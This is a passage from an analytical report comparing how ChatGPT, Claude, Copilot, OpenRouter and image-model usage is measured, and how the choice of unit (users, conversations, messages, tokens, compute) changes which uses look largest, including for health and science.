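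These exclusions could affect the trends as well as the levels. A programmer who stops pasting code into ChatGPT and starts using Codex is no longer counted in the technical row. If an employer buys a business subscription, its staff's work messages leave the data, but their personal messages stay in. Some of the apparent decline in work messages may therefore be work that moved to another product, and the Signals files can't show how much.

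A use can also grow while its share of messages shrinks. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found that work messages multiplied by 3.4 between June 2024 and June 2025, while other messages multiplied by 8, so work's share fell from 47% to 27%. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% in the same year, but total messages grew almost sixfold, so requests for technical help must have more than doubled.

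The share of ChatGPT use that is for work varies by plan. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), Rijo reports that about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan and 57.6% on the cheap Go plan were unrelated to work in September 2026. OpenAI sells advertising only on these two plans.

OpenAI matches each work message to a list of activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduced figures for 165 activities in nearly 100 countries. Making decisions is the most common activity in the United States, at 21.6% of work messages, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, and computer tasks fell to 6.7%. In the 2025 study, making decisions and solving problems was among the top two activities in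 every occupation with enough data to rank them. It came first among salespeople, ahead of selling. That may reflect how broad the category is as much as what salespeople do, since many questions at work could count as asking for help with a decision.

### Why OpenAI's two sets of figures differ

The categories come from the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. To sort messages by purpose, the study used nearly 1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, according to Harvard (2025). More than half of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text the user already had. The study also sorted messages by intent: 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither, as Search Engine Journal reported.

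The study put the non-work share at 53% in June 2024 and 73% in June 2025. Signals reports 48.4% for July 2024 and 67.8% for September 2026. The apparent drop of five percentage points in personal use between June 2025 and September 2026 could come entirely from the difference in method between the two series.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, written for the first version of Signals, explains the change. For the 2025 study, the researchers picked conversations at random and then took one message from each. For Signals, OpenAI picks messages at random. If one person sends a single message asking for a pasta recipe and another sends 19 messages about a business plan, the study's method would give the two conversations equal weight, while the Signals method would give the business plan 19 times as much.

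Work conversations don't have to be much longer than personal ones to explain the gap. If 47% of conversations in mid-2024 were for work, and those had 20% more messages than the rest, then about 52% of messages would be for work, which matches Signals. Looking things up probably takes fewer messages than most uses, which would explain why its share is lower in Signals. In the 2025 study, that share rose from 14% to 24% in a year. Southern notes a smaller rise in the new data, to about a fifth.

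Neither method is clearly better. Some people use one endless conversation for everything, which the older method counts as a single conversation. The newer method gives a lot of weight to people who type in short bursts. Some of the gap may also come from the classifier, because the study used GPT-5 to classify messages and the first version of Signals used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The versions of Signals don't match each other exactly either, since the third raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to 1 million and revised the figures for earlier months.

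Both series show that personal use grew faster than work use. The 2025 study grouped users by sign-up date and followed each group over time. More than two-thirds of the shift toward personal use happened within these groups, so it did not come mainly from new users who were less interested in work. After a year of using ChatGPT, people were sending a larger proportion of personal messages than they had at the start.

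People may try ChatGPT for a task at work and then find other uses for it, but the result would look much the same if the keenest office users in each group had moved to business accounts or other products. The analysis ends in mid-2025, and the user base has changed since. People with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of messages in September 2026, up from 42.2% in July 2024, and the share from users aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. It is unknown how much of the later growth in personal use came from newcomers.

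Other evidence suggests that people find more uses over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who had signed up six months earlier were sending 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried and so can't go down.

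*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) is an independent study of 300 people who used their rights under European data protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. They were heavy users, averaging 2,750 interactions each. Their 825,000 interactions covered a broader range of purposes over time, with substantial growth in health and mental health uses.

The same study found that conversations in which people took up a suggestion from ChatGPT had quadrupled. If ChatGPT answers a question about cholesterol, offers to write a meal plan and the user types "yes", the log will include a message about meal plans that the user might never have thought to send. Counts of what people use ChatGPT for therefore partly reflect how OpenAI designed it.

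### How much of it is about health?

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is the largest independent check on OpenAI's figures. Its opt-in panel of 73,852 US residents let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published results cover 3.4 million conversations from the panel's 65,689 adults. A language model read the user's messages in each conversation and chose the main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common subject, ahead of work and making images.

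The project has published several figures for health, all from the same panel:

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations mainly about health and medicine | 10.2% |
| Conversations with any health content, including emotional support | 22% |
| People with at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject | 49% |

The first two figures differ because the researchers used different coding rules. Suppose someone asks for a week of dinners suitable for a father with diabetes. Under the first rule, the model assigns each conversation one subject, which here might well be cooking. Under the second, a classifier checks every conversation for health content, so this one counts as health even if it is also about cooking.

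The second rule also defines health more broadly, including emotional support, which makes up 20% of the health conversations, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without emotional support, health would still make up 17.6% of all conversations, so at least 7 of the nearly 12 percentage points between the two results must come from conversations about other kinds of health that the first rule classifies under another subject.

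Assigning one subject to each conversation gives shares that add up to 100% and can be ranked. The 22% figure better shows how often people bring health problems to a chatbot, because a request for dinners that are safe for a diabetic is partly about health. Comparing that 22% with another subject's share under the first rule would be misleading, since the shares for money, food or family would probably also rise if the researchers checked every conversation for anything related to them.

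Even a ranking that uses one rule throughout depends on how its list divides the subjects. Health is one of the 28 entries. If the researchers had split it into illness, fitness and medicines, another subject might have come first and the website's headline would have been different. OpenAI's list also has a health entry, but it includes fitness, beauty and self-care, and Signals publishes it only as part of practical guidance. The entry probably also misses some health questions, because the classifier sorts by the kind of help a person wants. A question about blood pressure could count as seeking information, and a letter to a health insurer would probably count as writing.

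The two sources differ more on work. OpenAI labels 32.2% of messages as work-related. In the Rutgers University panel, work is the main subject of less than 10.2% of conversations, and of about one in nine at its mid-morning peak. OpenAI classifies work by the user's reason for asking, while Rutgers classifies it by subject, so a nurse who checks a drug dose during a shift would count under work for OpenAI and probably under health for Rutgers. This difference in definition is probably the main reason for the gap, although OpenAI also counts messages from around the world and Rutgers counts conversations in one country.

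The panel also gives some idea of how people use ChatGPT in their personal lives. About 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. In 53% of those, people asked about their own taxes, benefits, documents or legal situation, and in 43% they asked about society at large. In four out of five conversations about health, people asked a question, and in only 6% they asked ChatGPT to write or produce something. Much of what OpenAI calls non-work seems to be everyday paperwork and worries, which people might otherwise have taken to a search engine, a relative or a professional.

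### How many people use chatbots for each purpose?

Unlike usage logs and panels, surveys can also reach people who don't use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half use chatbots. ChatGPT is the most popular, used by 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew had previously put the question only to people who had heard of ChatGPT. About six in ten adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, a kind of use that chatbot logs don't record.

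According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 51% of U.S. adults don't use chatbots at all and 24% use them every day, including 4% who do so "almost constantly". Frequent users dominate any count of messages, because someone who sends ten a day sends as many in a week as 70 people who send one a week.

The survey also asked people what they use chatbots for. The second column below gives the results from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. The third gives those results as a share of chatbot users (dividing by 49%), and the last gives the most comparable figure from ChatGPT conversations.

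| Purpose | US adults who ever do this | Chatbot users who ever do this | Share of ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% | About 20% of messages |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 49% | 8.8% of messages (all media) |
| Medical advice | 20% | 41% | 10.2% of conversations (mainly health) |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 4.4% of conversations |
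| Companionship | 4% | 8% | No separate figure |

The last column is only a rough match, because it covers one chatbot and the rows mix two units and two populations. Still, in every row that has both, the figure for people is far larger than the share of use. This is expected, because a person counts once for each purpose, however often they use a chatbot for it. Someone who has asked about a rash once in two years and asked ChatGPT to look something up several hundred times counts once for medical advice and once for looking things up.

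Pew's figures imply that 41% of chatbot users have sought medical advice, and 49% of the Rutgers panel had a conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. These figures are more consistent than they look, since the second also includes people who asked about health without wanting advice and so should be a little higher. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) lists some of the reasons people use chatbots for health, which range from working out a diagnosis without a doctor to understanding what a doctor has already said.

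Pew also found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. This is a share of workers, so it can't go in the table with the others. It is close to OpenAI's 32.2% only by coincidence, because OpenAI's figure is a share of messages, which could fall even if the share of workers doubled.

These two kinds of figure are useful for different questions. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, the number of people who ever ask about medicines shows how many the problem could reach. The share of messages is a better guide to how a company's computing time is divided among uses. A company can make a use sound common by quoting the share of people, or rare by quoting the share of messages, and both figures can be accurate.

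### Why did a ranking of forum posts put therapy first?

In 2025 Harvard Business Review published Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking of the uses of generative AI, which he based on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora where people describe how they use AI. Therapy and companionship ranked first. A few months later, OpenAI's study found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

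People write forum posts about the uses of AI that they think are worth telling strangers about. Suppose 1,000 users have all had ChatGPT correct an email, and one in a thousand writes about it. That makes one post. If 200 of them have also used it for emotional support, the proportion Pew's survey implies, and one in 50 of those writes about it, that makes four posts. Posts about emotional support would then outnumber posts about email by four to one, no matter how many emails ChatGPT had corrected for these users.

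Forum posts also don't show how often people do something. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night and someone who did so once after a funeral may each write one post. A ranking of posts is therefore closer to Pew's count of people than to a usage log, but it overrepresents the more striking uses. Emotional support and companionship come last in Pew's list, which doesn't depend on who chooses to post.

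The 1.9% may be too low, however. OpenAI's classifier gives each message a single label based on the help requested. A message that describes a painful break-up and asks for help writing to the other person would probably be labelled personal writing. Rutgers, which counts emotional support as part of health whatever else a conversation is about, arrives at about 4.4%. People who use ChatGPT as a therapist may also be more likely than others to delete their accounts or opt out of having their conversations used for training, and OpenAI's sample excludes both groups. ChatGPT's logs also don't cover companionship apps such as Character.ai.

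None of this would bring therapy close to first place. Even a generous count puts it at 4.4% of conversations in the Rutgers panel, less than half the share that are mainly about health. The ranking is better evidence of which uses people find memorable than of which are most common. One conversation after a death in the family may matter more to someone than a hundred requests for recipes, and message counts don't measure that.

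The 1.9% figure is also more than a year old. Small talk, relationships, role-play and messages that couldn't be classified now make up about a sixth of ChatGPT messages, but Signals groups the detailed labels into seven broad topics, so outsiders can't tell how much of that sixth is emotional support. OpenAI's classifier already assigns the detailed labels, so the company could publish the monthly figure for relationships and personal reflection without collecting more data.

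## How do the results change with the product and the unit of counting?

People use other AI products very differently from ChatGPT. Claude's users do far more programming than ChatGPT's. Employees use Microsoft's workplace assistant almost entirely for their jobs. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of competing models, software agents now send most of the text. The unit of counting can matter as much as the product, because the use that accounts for the most conversations may account for the fewest tokens.

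### Claude in chat and in programming tools

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports that match conversations with Claude to the tasks people do in different occupations, using the same US government database as OpenAI. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, reports that tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025. Most of these tasks involved programming. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 46% of records from Anthropic's API. Fixing errors in software was the most common task in both places, at 6% of conversations and about one in ten API records. On ChatGPT, programming, mathematics and data analysis together make up less than 5% of messages.

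Programming's share of chat conversations had fallen from a peak of 40% in March 2025, while its share of API records had edged up. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), the March edition, attributes this to programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which reaches the model through the API. The move also changes the count, because Claude Code splits a job into many small calls and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. A request for a login page is one conversation in chat, but in Claude Code it might produce dozens of records as the agent reads files, writes the page and fixes its mistakes. Programming's share of API records could therefore rise even if nobody asked for more code.

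The March edition reports that computing made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, and that this share had fallen by 18% since August. But an 18% fall from even the 40% peak would leave less than 33%, so one of the figures is either wrong or calculated on a different basis. The size of the general move towards the API is therefore less clear than the move itself.

Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. If the rest was work, its share stayed at 46%, so the rise in personal use doesn't show that people were turning away from work. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and notes that a wave of new sign-ups had brought in more casual users.

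Anthropic's June 2026 report adds Cowork, a product for longer tasks, and samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each used about a week of data. Personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If traffic were equal every day, the weekly average would be about 39%. Some topics vary much more. Tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would have made tax advice look like one of Claude's main uses.

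The June report also classifies conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, compared with 35% for computing tasks in February. Some of the difference may come from the new period and the addition of Cowork, but much of it probably comes from classifying outputs instead of tasks. For example, a conversation in which a programmer asks why a program keeps crashing counts as computing in the March edition and as an explanation in the June one.

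Outputs also vary with the purpose of the conversation. Only 6% of personal conversations produced a document, compared with 20% of work conversations. Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%).

### Assistants that employers provide

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which employees at more than a million companies use. It estimates that 82 to 89% of use is for work and about 10% is personal. On ChatGPT's consumer plans, by contrast, only about a third of messages are for work.

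Much of this difference comes from the product. Employers provide Copilot, which can search company files, and people may not want to ask about a rash from an account their employer manages. The same person could appear in Microsoft's data as an accountant editing a report and in OpenAI's as a parent planning a birthday party. Neither dataset shows how that person's use of AI divides between work and the rest of life.

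Microsoft's researchers sampled 175,274 Copilot chat prompts over a week in February 2026, one from each conversation. Almost 60% asked for information or for improvements to existing text, with text editing making up nearly a quarter of the total. Only a little over 2% were for entertainment or casual chat. The sample excludes schools and data that must stay in the European Union. It also excludes Copilot features inside other programs, so it probably understates summarising, because people can summarise an email thread in Outlook without opening the chat.

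*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz et al., 2026) examined ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to large organisations, using 8.7 million messages from 973 of them. It counted tasks by share of users and by share of messages. In a given week, more than half of active users did some technical writing or documentation, and nearly half did technical computer work. Many users also did legal work, market research and financial tasks, but these made up a relatively small share of messages.

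Counting messages also gives more weight to junior staff. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. An executive's question about closing a factory could matter more than fifty questions from a trainee about spreadsheets, and Chatterji and colleagues warn against treating message volume as a full measure of economic importance.

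### Do people's uses change, or do the people change?

OpenAI's 2025 study found that people who joined ChatGPT at the same time moved towards personal use as the months passed. On Claude.ai, by contrast, people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal use, compared with 44% for the newest users. This doesn't prove that people shift towards work as they gain experience, because the early users included more programmers, and those who got little out of Claude had probably left before Anthropic took its sample.

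Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, from April to September 2024. Looking up simple facts fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while generating text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less, and most of the shift came from new users whose habits were different from the start. The data are two years old, but they show that a product's mix of uses can change even if individual users keep doing the same things. The drift towards personal use has so far been found only in ChatGPT, and may not hold for chatbots in general.

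The same study found that users of WildChat, the public collection of conversations that OpenAI used to check its classifiers, most resembled Bing Copilot's heaviest users. Among the least active WildChat users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among the least active Bing Copilot users. A classifier can therefore do well on WildChat with relatively little testing on the short, casual questions that occasional users ask.

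### Images

Google's analysis of its Nano Banana image models shows how easily a count can pass for a share of use. People had made more than 50 billion images with them by May 2026. Tucker-Ray and colleagues sorted a sample of conversations from early 2026 into groups and published the number of groups in each category:

| Category | Groups of conversations |
|---|---|
| Social media and viral trends | 375 |
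| Branding and marketing | 191 |
| Products for sale | 135 |
| Architecture and interiors | 66 |
| Education and technical information | 64 |

Social and viral images account for 45% of the groups, but this is weak evidence of their share of use, because one group may contain far more conversations than another. The researchers also kept only recreational groups that matched trends they had already found in the press, on social media and in blog posts, so pictures made for fun that followed no known trend are missing. If such pictures are common, as seems likely, education's true share is smaller than the table suggests.

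The results are better evidence of how varied the requests are. The groups include "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing", diagrams of organic chemistry, floor plans and photographs of jewellery for online shops. Where the classifier could identify who was asking for scientific illustrations, most were students or individual researchers. Absurd humour and meme formats were surprisingly rare, even among the viral images. But the classifier read only the text of each request, so it could not tell the purpose if someone uploaded two photographs and typed "make this look like this".

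### Traffic between programs

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one API, so its records show what developers choose when switching is easy. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Programming's share of tokens grew from about 11% early in 2025 to more than half by November.

Programming requests on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones, so if they made up half of all tokens, they would have been only about 20 to 25% of requests.

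OpenRouter's categories are rough. It classifies about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who agree to share data in return for a discount, and the classifier uses at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens, so this covers roughly the first 1% of them. The "science" category also makes scientific use look much larger than it was, because about 80% of its tokens concerned machine learning and AI, and only a small remainder could have been about physics, biology or medicine.

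Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. Roleplay, meaning interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, made up around 52% of their tokens, and programming 15 to 20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract roleplay because they often have fewer content filters. By June 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to a named model, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. The 52% figure can't be assumed to apply to this larger share, because agents have greatly changed the traffic since then.

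OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the service processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. The share sent through access keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic rose from 19% to 79% over that period. Other use still grew about twelvefold, from roughly 4 trillion tokens a week to more than 50 trillion. Agents call a model many times to finish one task and may reread their own work hundreds of times, so much of the new volume is repeated text.

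Models rank differently by spending than by tokens processed. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. One DeepSeek model handled nearly a third of the total. The three American models in the top nine, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, together handled about 9%. But customers spent the most on writing and changing software, and Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, compared with 10.1% for the leading Chinese model. These figures come from the news site China.org.cn's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026).

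Weekly token counts are also unstable. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, the leading DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens, down 28%, or about 30 trillion. The drop alone was more than five times what the whole service had handled in a week a year earlier. A few large customers switching models could probably cause a drop that large without any change in what most people do.

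### What each unit measures

| Unit | A use looks large when | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Many people try it, even once | How many people could a benefit or harm reach? |
| Conversations | People start it often | How often do people turn to AI for this? |
| Messages | It takes a lot of back-and-forth | Where do people put their effort? |
| Tokens | It involves long texts or agents | How much text do models process for this? |
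| Computing power | It needs long texts and large models | What do the data centres run? |
| Revenue | Customers pay well for it | Which uses could pay for research? |

Counting messages is a poor way to compare products. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single user message. If messages are counted, an article written in chat or Cowork would typically count 13 times as much as one written in Claude Code, even though the results might be the same.

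Counting tokens solves that problem but gives more weight to requests with long inputs. On OpenRouter in late 2025, the average request contained more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so input made up over 90% of the tokens. A question about a long contract therefore counts for far more than the same question about a short one, though it may not be any more useful.

Figures in the June report show how the ranking can change between conversations and tokens. Among work conversations, a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, and building an app uses more than three times as many. In an invented mix of 100 work conversations, 45 are explanations, 37 are documents and 18 are apps. If a document uses the median number of tokens, counted as one unit, and an app uses three units, the explanations use about 9 units in total, the documents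 37 and the apps 54, which reverses the ranking by conversations.

| Output | Conversations | Units of tokens per conversation | Total units of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 45 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Documents | 37 | 1 | 37 |
| Apps | 18 | 3 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | | 100 |

Both totals are 100, so the numbers are also percentages. Explanations rank first by conversations and last by tokens, and the reverse is true of apps. If one programmer had all 18 app conversations, that person would account for more than half of the tokens. The real gap may be larger because the calculation uses medians. A few very long programming sessions would raise the average for apps, and therefore their share of the tokens, without changing the median.

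Counting by computing power would change the shares again, since a large model uses more of it per token than a small one. If the app conversations ran on a model that needed twice as much computing power per token as the others, apps would account for 70% of the total. The direction of that assumption is plausible, because in the June data 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's more powerful and expensive class of model, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. None of these studies measures computing power directly, so tokens are the nearest public substitute.

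A use's share of revenue can differ from its share of usage. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays the same for ten questions as for a thousand. OpenRouter customers usually pay by the token. In 2025, health, finance and academic work there had low volumes but above-average prices per token, so they made up a larger share of spending than of tokens.

None of the units measures how much good a use does. Anthropic found that work conversations generally used more tokens when they resembled the tasks of better-paid occupations, and interprets this as a sign that computing costs rise with the value of the work. But there are large exceptions, such as pharmacists, who earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants although conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Checking whether two drugs are safe together may take only a few lines.

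The right unit depends on the claim being tested. It is computing power for Altman's case for data centres and revenue for Friar's. For OpenAI's claim that ordinary people benefit from ChatGPT, the first thing to count is users, because the number of people who get useful answers matters more to that claim than the number of answers each person gets.

### Uses missing from the public data

Use of privately run open-weight models is the hardest to observe, because neither the maker nor OpenRouter has a record of it. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell. The missing use probably includes a lot of roleplay and sexual content, as well as requests that commercial chatbots refuse. It also includes work by hospitals and law firms that cannot send confidential files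 to another company. Published usage figures therefore probably understate both misuse and some valuable professional work, and nobody knows which they understate more.

Most business use is missing as well. Anthropic's API data cover only traffic that customers send to it directly, not traffic from those who reach Claude through another company. OpenAI's public statistics on consumers exclude business accounts, and its study of ChatGPT Enterprise excludes the API. These gaps make AI use look more personal and conversational than it is. The missing data probably include a great deal of routine work, such as sorting documents and answering customers. Office and administrative tasks were already 13% of Anthropic's API records in November 2025.

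The available business data skew towards large companies. Among US public companies, those that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the rest. Small firms may use AI differently, or their staff may use personal accounts that are counted in the consumer figures.

None of these datasets has a separate category for government and military use. A civil servant drafting a letter may appear as an ordinary office worker, while work on classified networks would not appear at all. The inventories that US agencies publish list systems, so one that a single analyst opens twice a year counts as much as one that thousands of staff use daily. Leaving out intelligence and military work makes AI look more civilian than it is. The effect on shares of users or messages may be slight, but a single intelligence or military use can have far greater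 consequences than a million everyday requests, such as those for recipes.

Statistics about customers also leave out developers' own use of their models. A laboratory may run its models for weeks to write code, test new training methods or search for proofs. Counting this use would barely change the number of users, but it could greatly change the shares of tokens and computing power. Leaving it out probably understates research in AI, mathematics and science, which biases the comparison against developers who cite scientific discovery as a use. Only the developers know how much computing power this research takes, since the published results don't show it. They could publish the figure by broad purpose without exposing any customer's data.

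## How much use serves the cited benefits?

Roughly half of ChatGPT use is for work, schoolwork or health, areas where developers promise benefits to ordinary users. Well under 1% is for advanced science, the subject of their largest promises. The estimate of half is the sum of the 32% of messages for work, the 10% that asked for tutoring or teaching in OpenAI's 2025 study, and the 10% of conversations mainly about health. These figures use different units and come from different years and countries, so the total could easily be off by ten percentage points.

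Counts of use by topic don't measure benefits, since they include patients who follow bad advice. The evidence on benefits is much better for some uses than for others. Researchers have run good trials of tutoring and a few on health, and have counted finished software, but most of the evidence for science is scientists' own estimates.

### How much use is advanced science?

OpenAI counted 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users. The number of messages had grown by 47% during 2025. OpenAI did not give these figures as shares of all use, but its 2025 study reported totals of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users that July, which the software company Panto repeats in a collection of statistics.

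More recent totals lower the shares slightly. OpenAI's January report mentions more than 800 million users, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) gives about 900 million for late February. There seems to be no official message total newer than the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion a day, which Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists as the latest. If each user still sent about 26 messages a week, 800 to 900 million users would send 21 to 23 billion a week.

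| Weekly total | Size | Share that is advanced science |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, July 2025 | 18 billion | 0.05% |
| Messages, early 2026 (estimate) | 21–23 billion | 0.04% |
| Users, July 2025 | 700 million | 0.19% |
| Users, January 2026 | 800 million | 0.16% |
| Users, February 2026 | 900 million | 0.14% |

These shares depend heavily on the definition of "advanced", which covers only research questions at graduate level or above. A cancer researcher's request to shorten a grant application might not count, although the grant could matter more than any calculation. OpenAI reports that its advanced users send about 3.5 times as many messages as a baseline user. If the baseline is the average of 26 a week, they send about 90, of which only six or seven are advanced. Counting all 90 as science would raise its share to a little over 0.5% of messages, but that is an overestimate because scientists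 also send messages unrelated to their work.

The count of 8.4 million messages includes some work that few people would think of as the science AI was promised to advance. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* reports that the most common fields for advanced research were computer science, data science and AI, so people were probably using some of the messages to help build more AI.

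A substantial proportion of scientists could be using ChatGPT even though scientific work is a small share of its use. Scientists make up 0.1% of people, or around 8 million worldwide. If all 1.3 million users in OpenAI's group were scientists, about one in six of the world's scientists would be asking ChatGPT an advanced question each week. The true proportion is lower because the group includes students and engineers.

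On Claude, scientific tasks rose from 6% to over 7% of use between the start of 2025 and August, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. That is about 150 times the share reported for ChatGPT messages. Claude's users are more technical, but most of the gap probably exists because the Claude figure counts every scientific task, while the ChatGPT figure counts only the hardest questions.

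### Does it speed up research?

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved include the time spent checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it keeps a little over five. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

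About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. A growing backlog means that ideas are arriving faster than scientists can test them, but it doesn't show whether the ideas are good. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

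OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages sent over 34 days in August and September 2026 by 1,819 academics in a programme that gives them free access to OpenAI's models. They averaged about 66 scientific messages per person per week, ten times the rate of *advanced* messages among the users in the January report. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Only 0.4% of messages were requests for the model to carry out a piece of research from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

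OpenAI also surveyed 251 participants, who estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The Chinese news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) adds that they estimated nearly three times as long for coding and twice as long for developing ideas. About 45% said the answers were less valuable because they had to be checked or corrected. The report quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse. The participants had applied for the programme and then chosen to answer a survey about AI.

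A trial that METR ran in early 2025 supports Glynn's doubt. Its 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at timing themselves.

### Why faster tasks may not mean equally faster science

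Even if the estimates are right, a project speeds up only as much as its slow parts allow. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and compared them with estimates of how researchers spend their time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of sessions in chat and Cowork | Share of Claude Code sessions |
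|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Gathering data often involves physical work, such as growing cells or catching fish. If AI doesn't speed this up but makes everything else 1.9 times as fast, a project would take 0.286 + 0.714/1.9 = 0.66 of its former time, so a researcher could finish about 1.5 times as many. If everything except gathering data took no time, a researcher could finish at most 3.5 times as many.

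The limit is higher in fields with little physical work. Anthropic's researchers modelled statistics and computer science and got about twice the current output with today's AI, and up to 15 or 16 times the current output if AI fully automated every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios based on the researchers' assumptions, not forecasts, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The assumptions matter because doubling the number of papers doubles the number of discoveries only if the extra papers are as good as the others.

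The 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked forming ideas as the most important activity for research results, yet it accounts for few of the sessions Anthropic counted. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, the web page for its study, reports that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Both findings can be true because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted sessions. A scientist who asks for ideas in one session and analyses data in the next 24 would count towards OpenAI's 68%, but only 4% of their sessions would count as forming ideas. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas, and that others may get ideas during sessions it labelled as something else.

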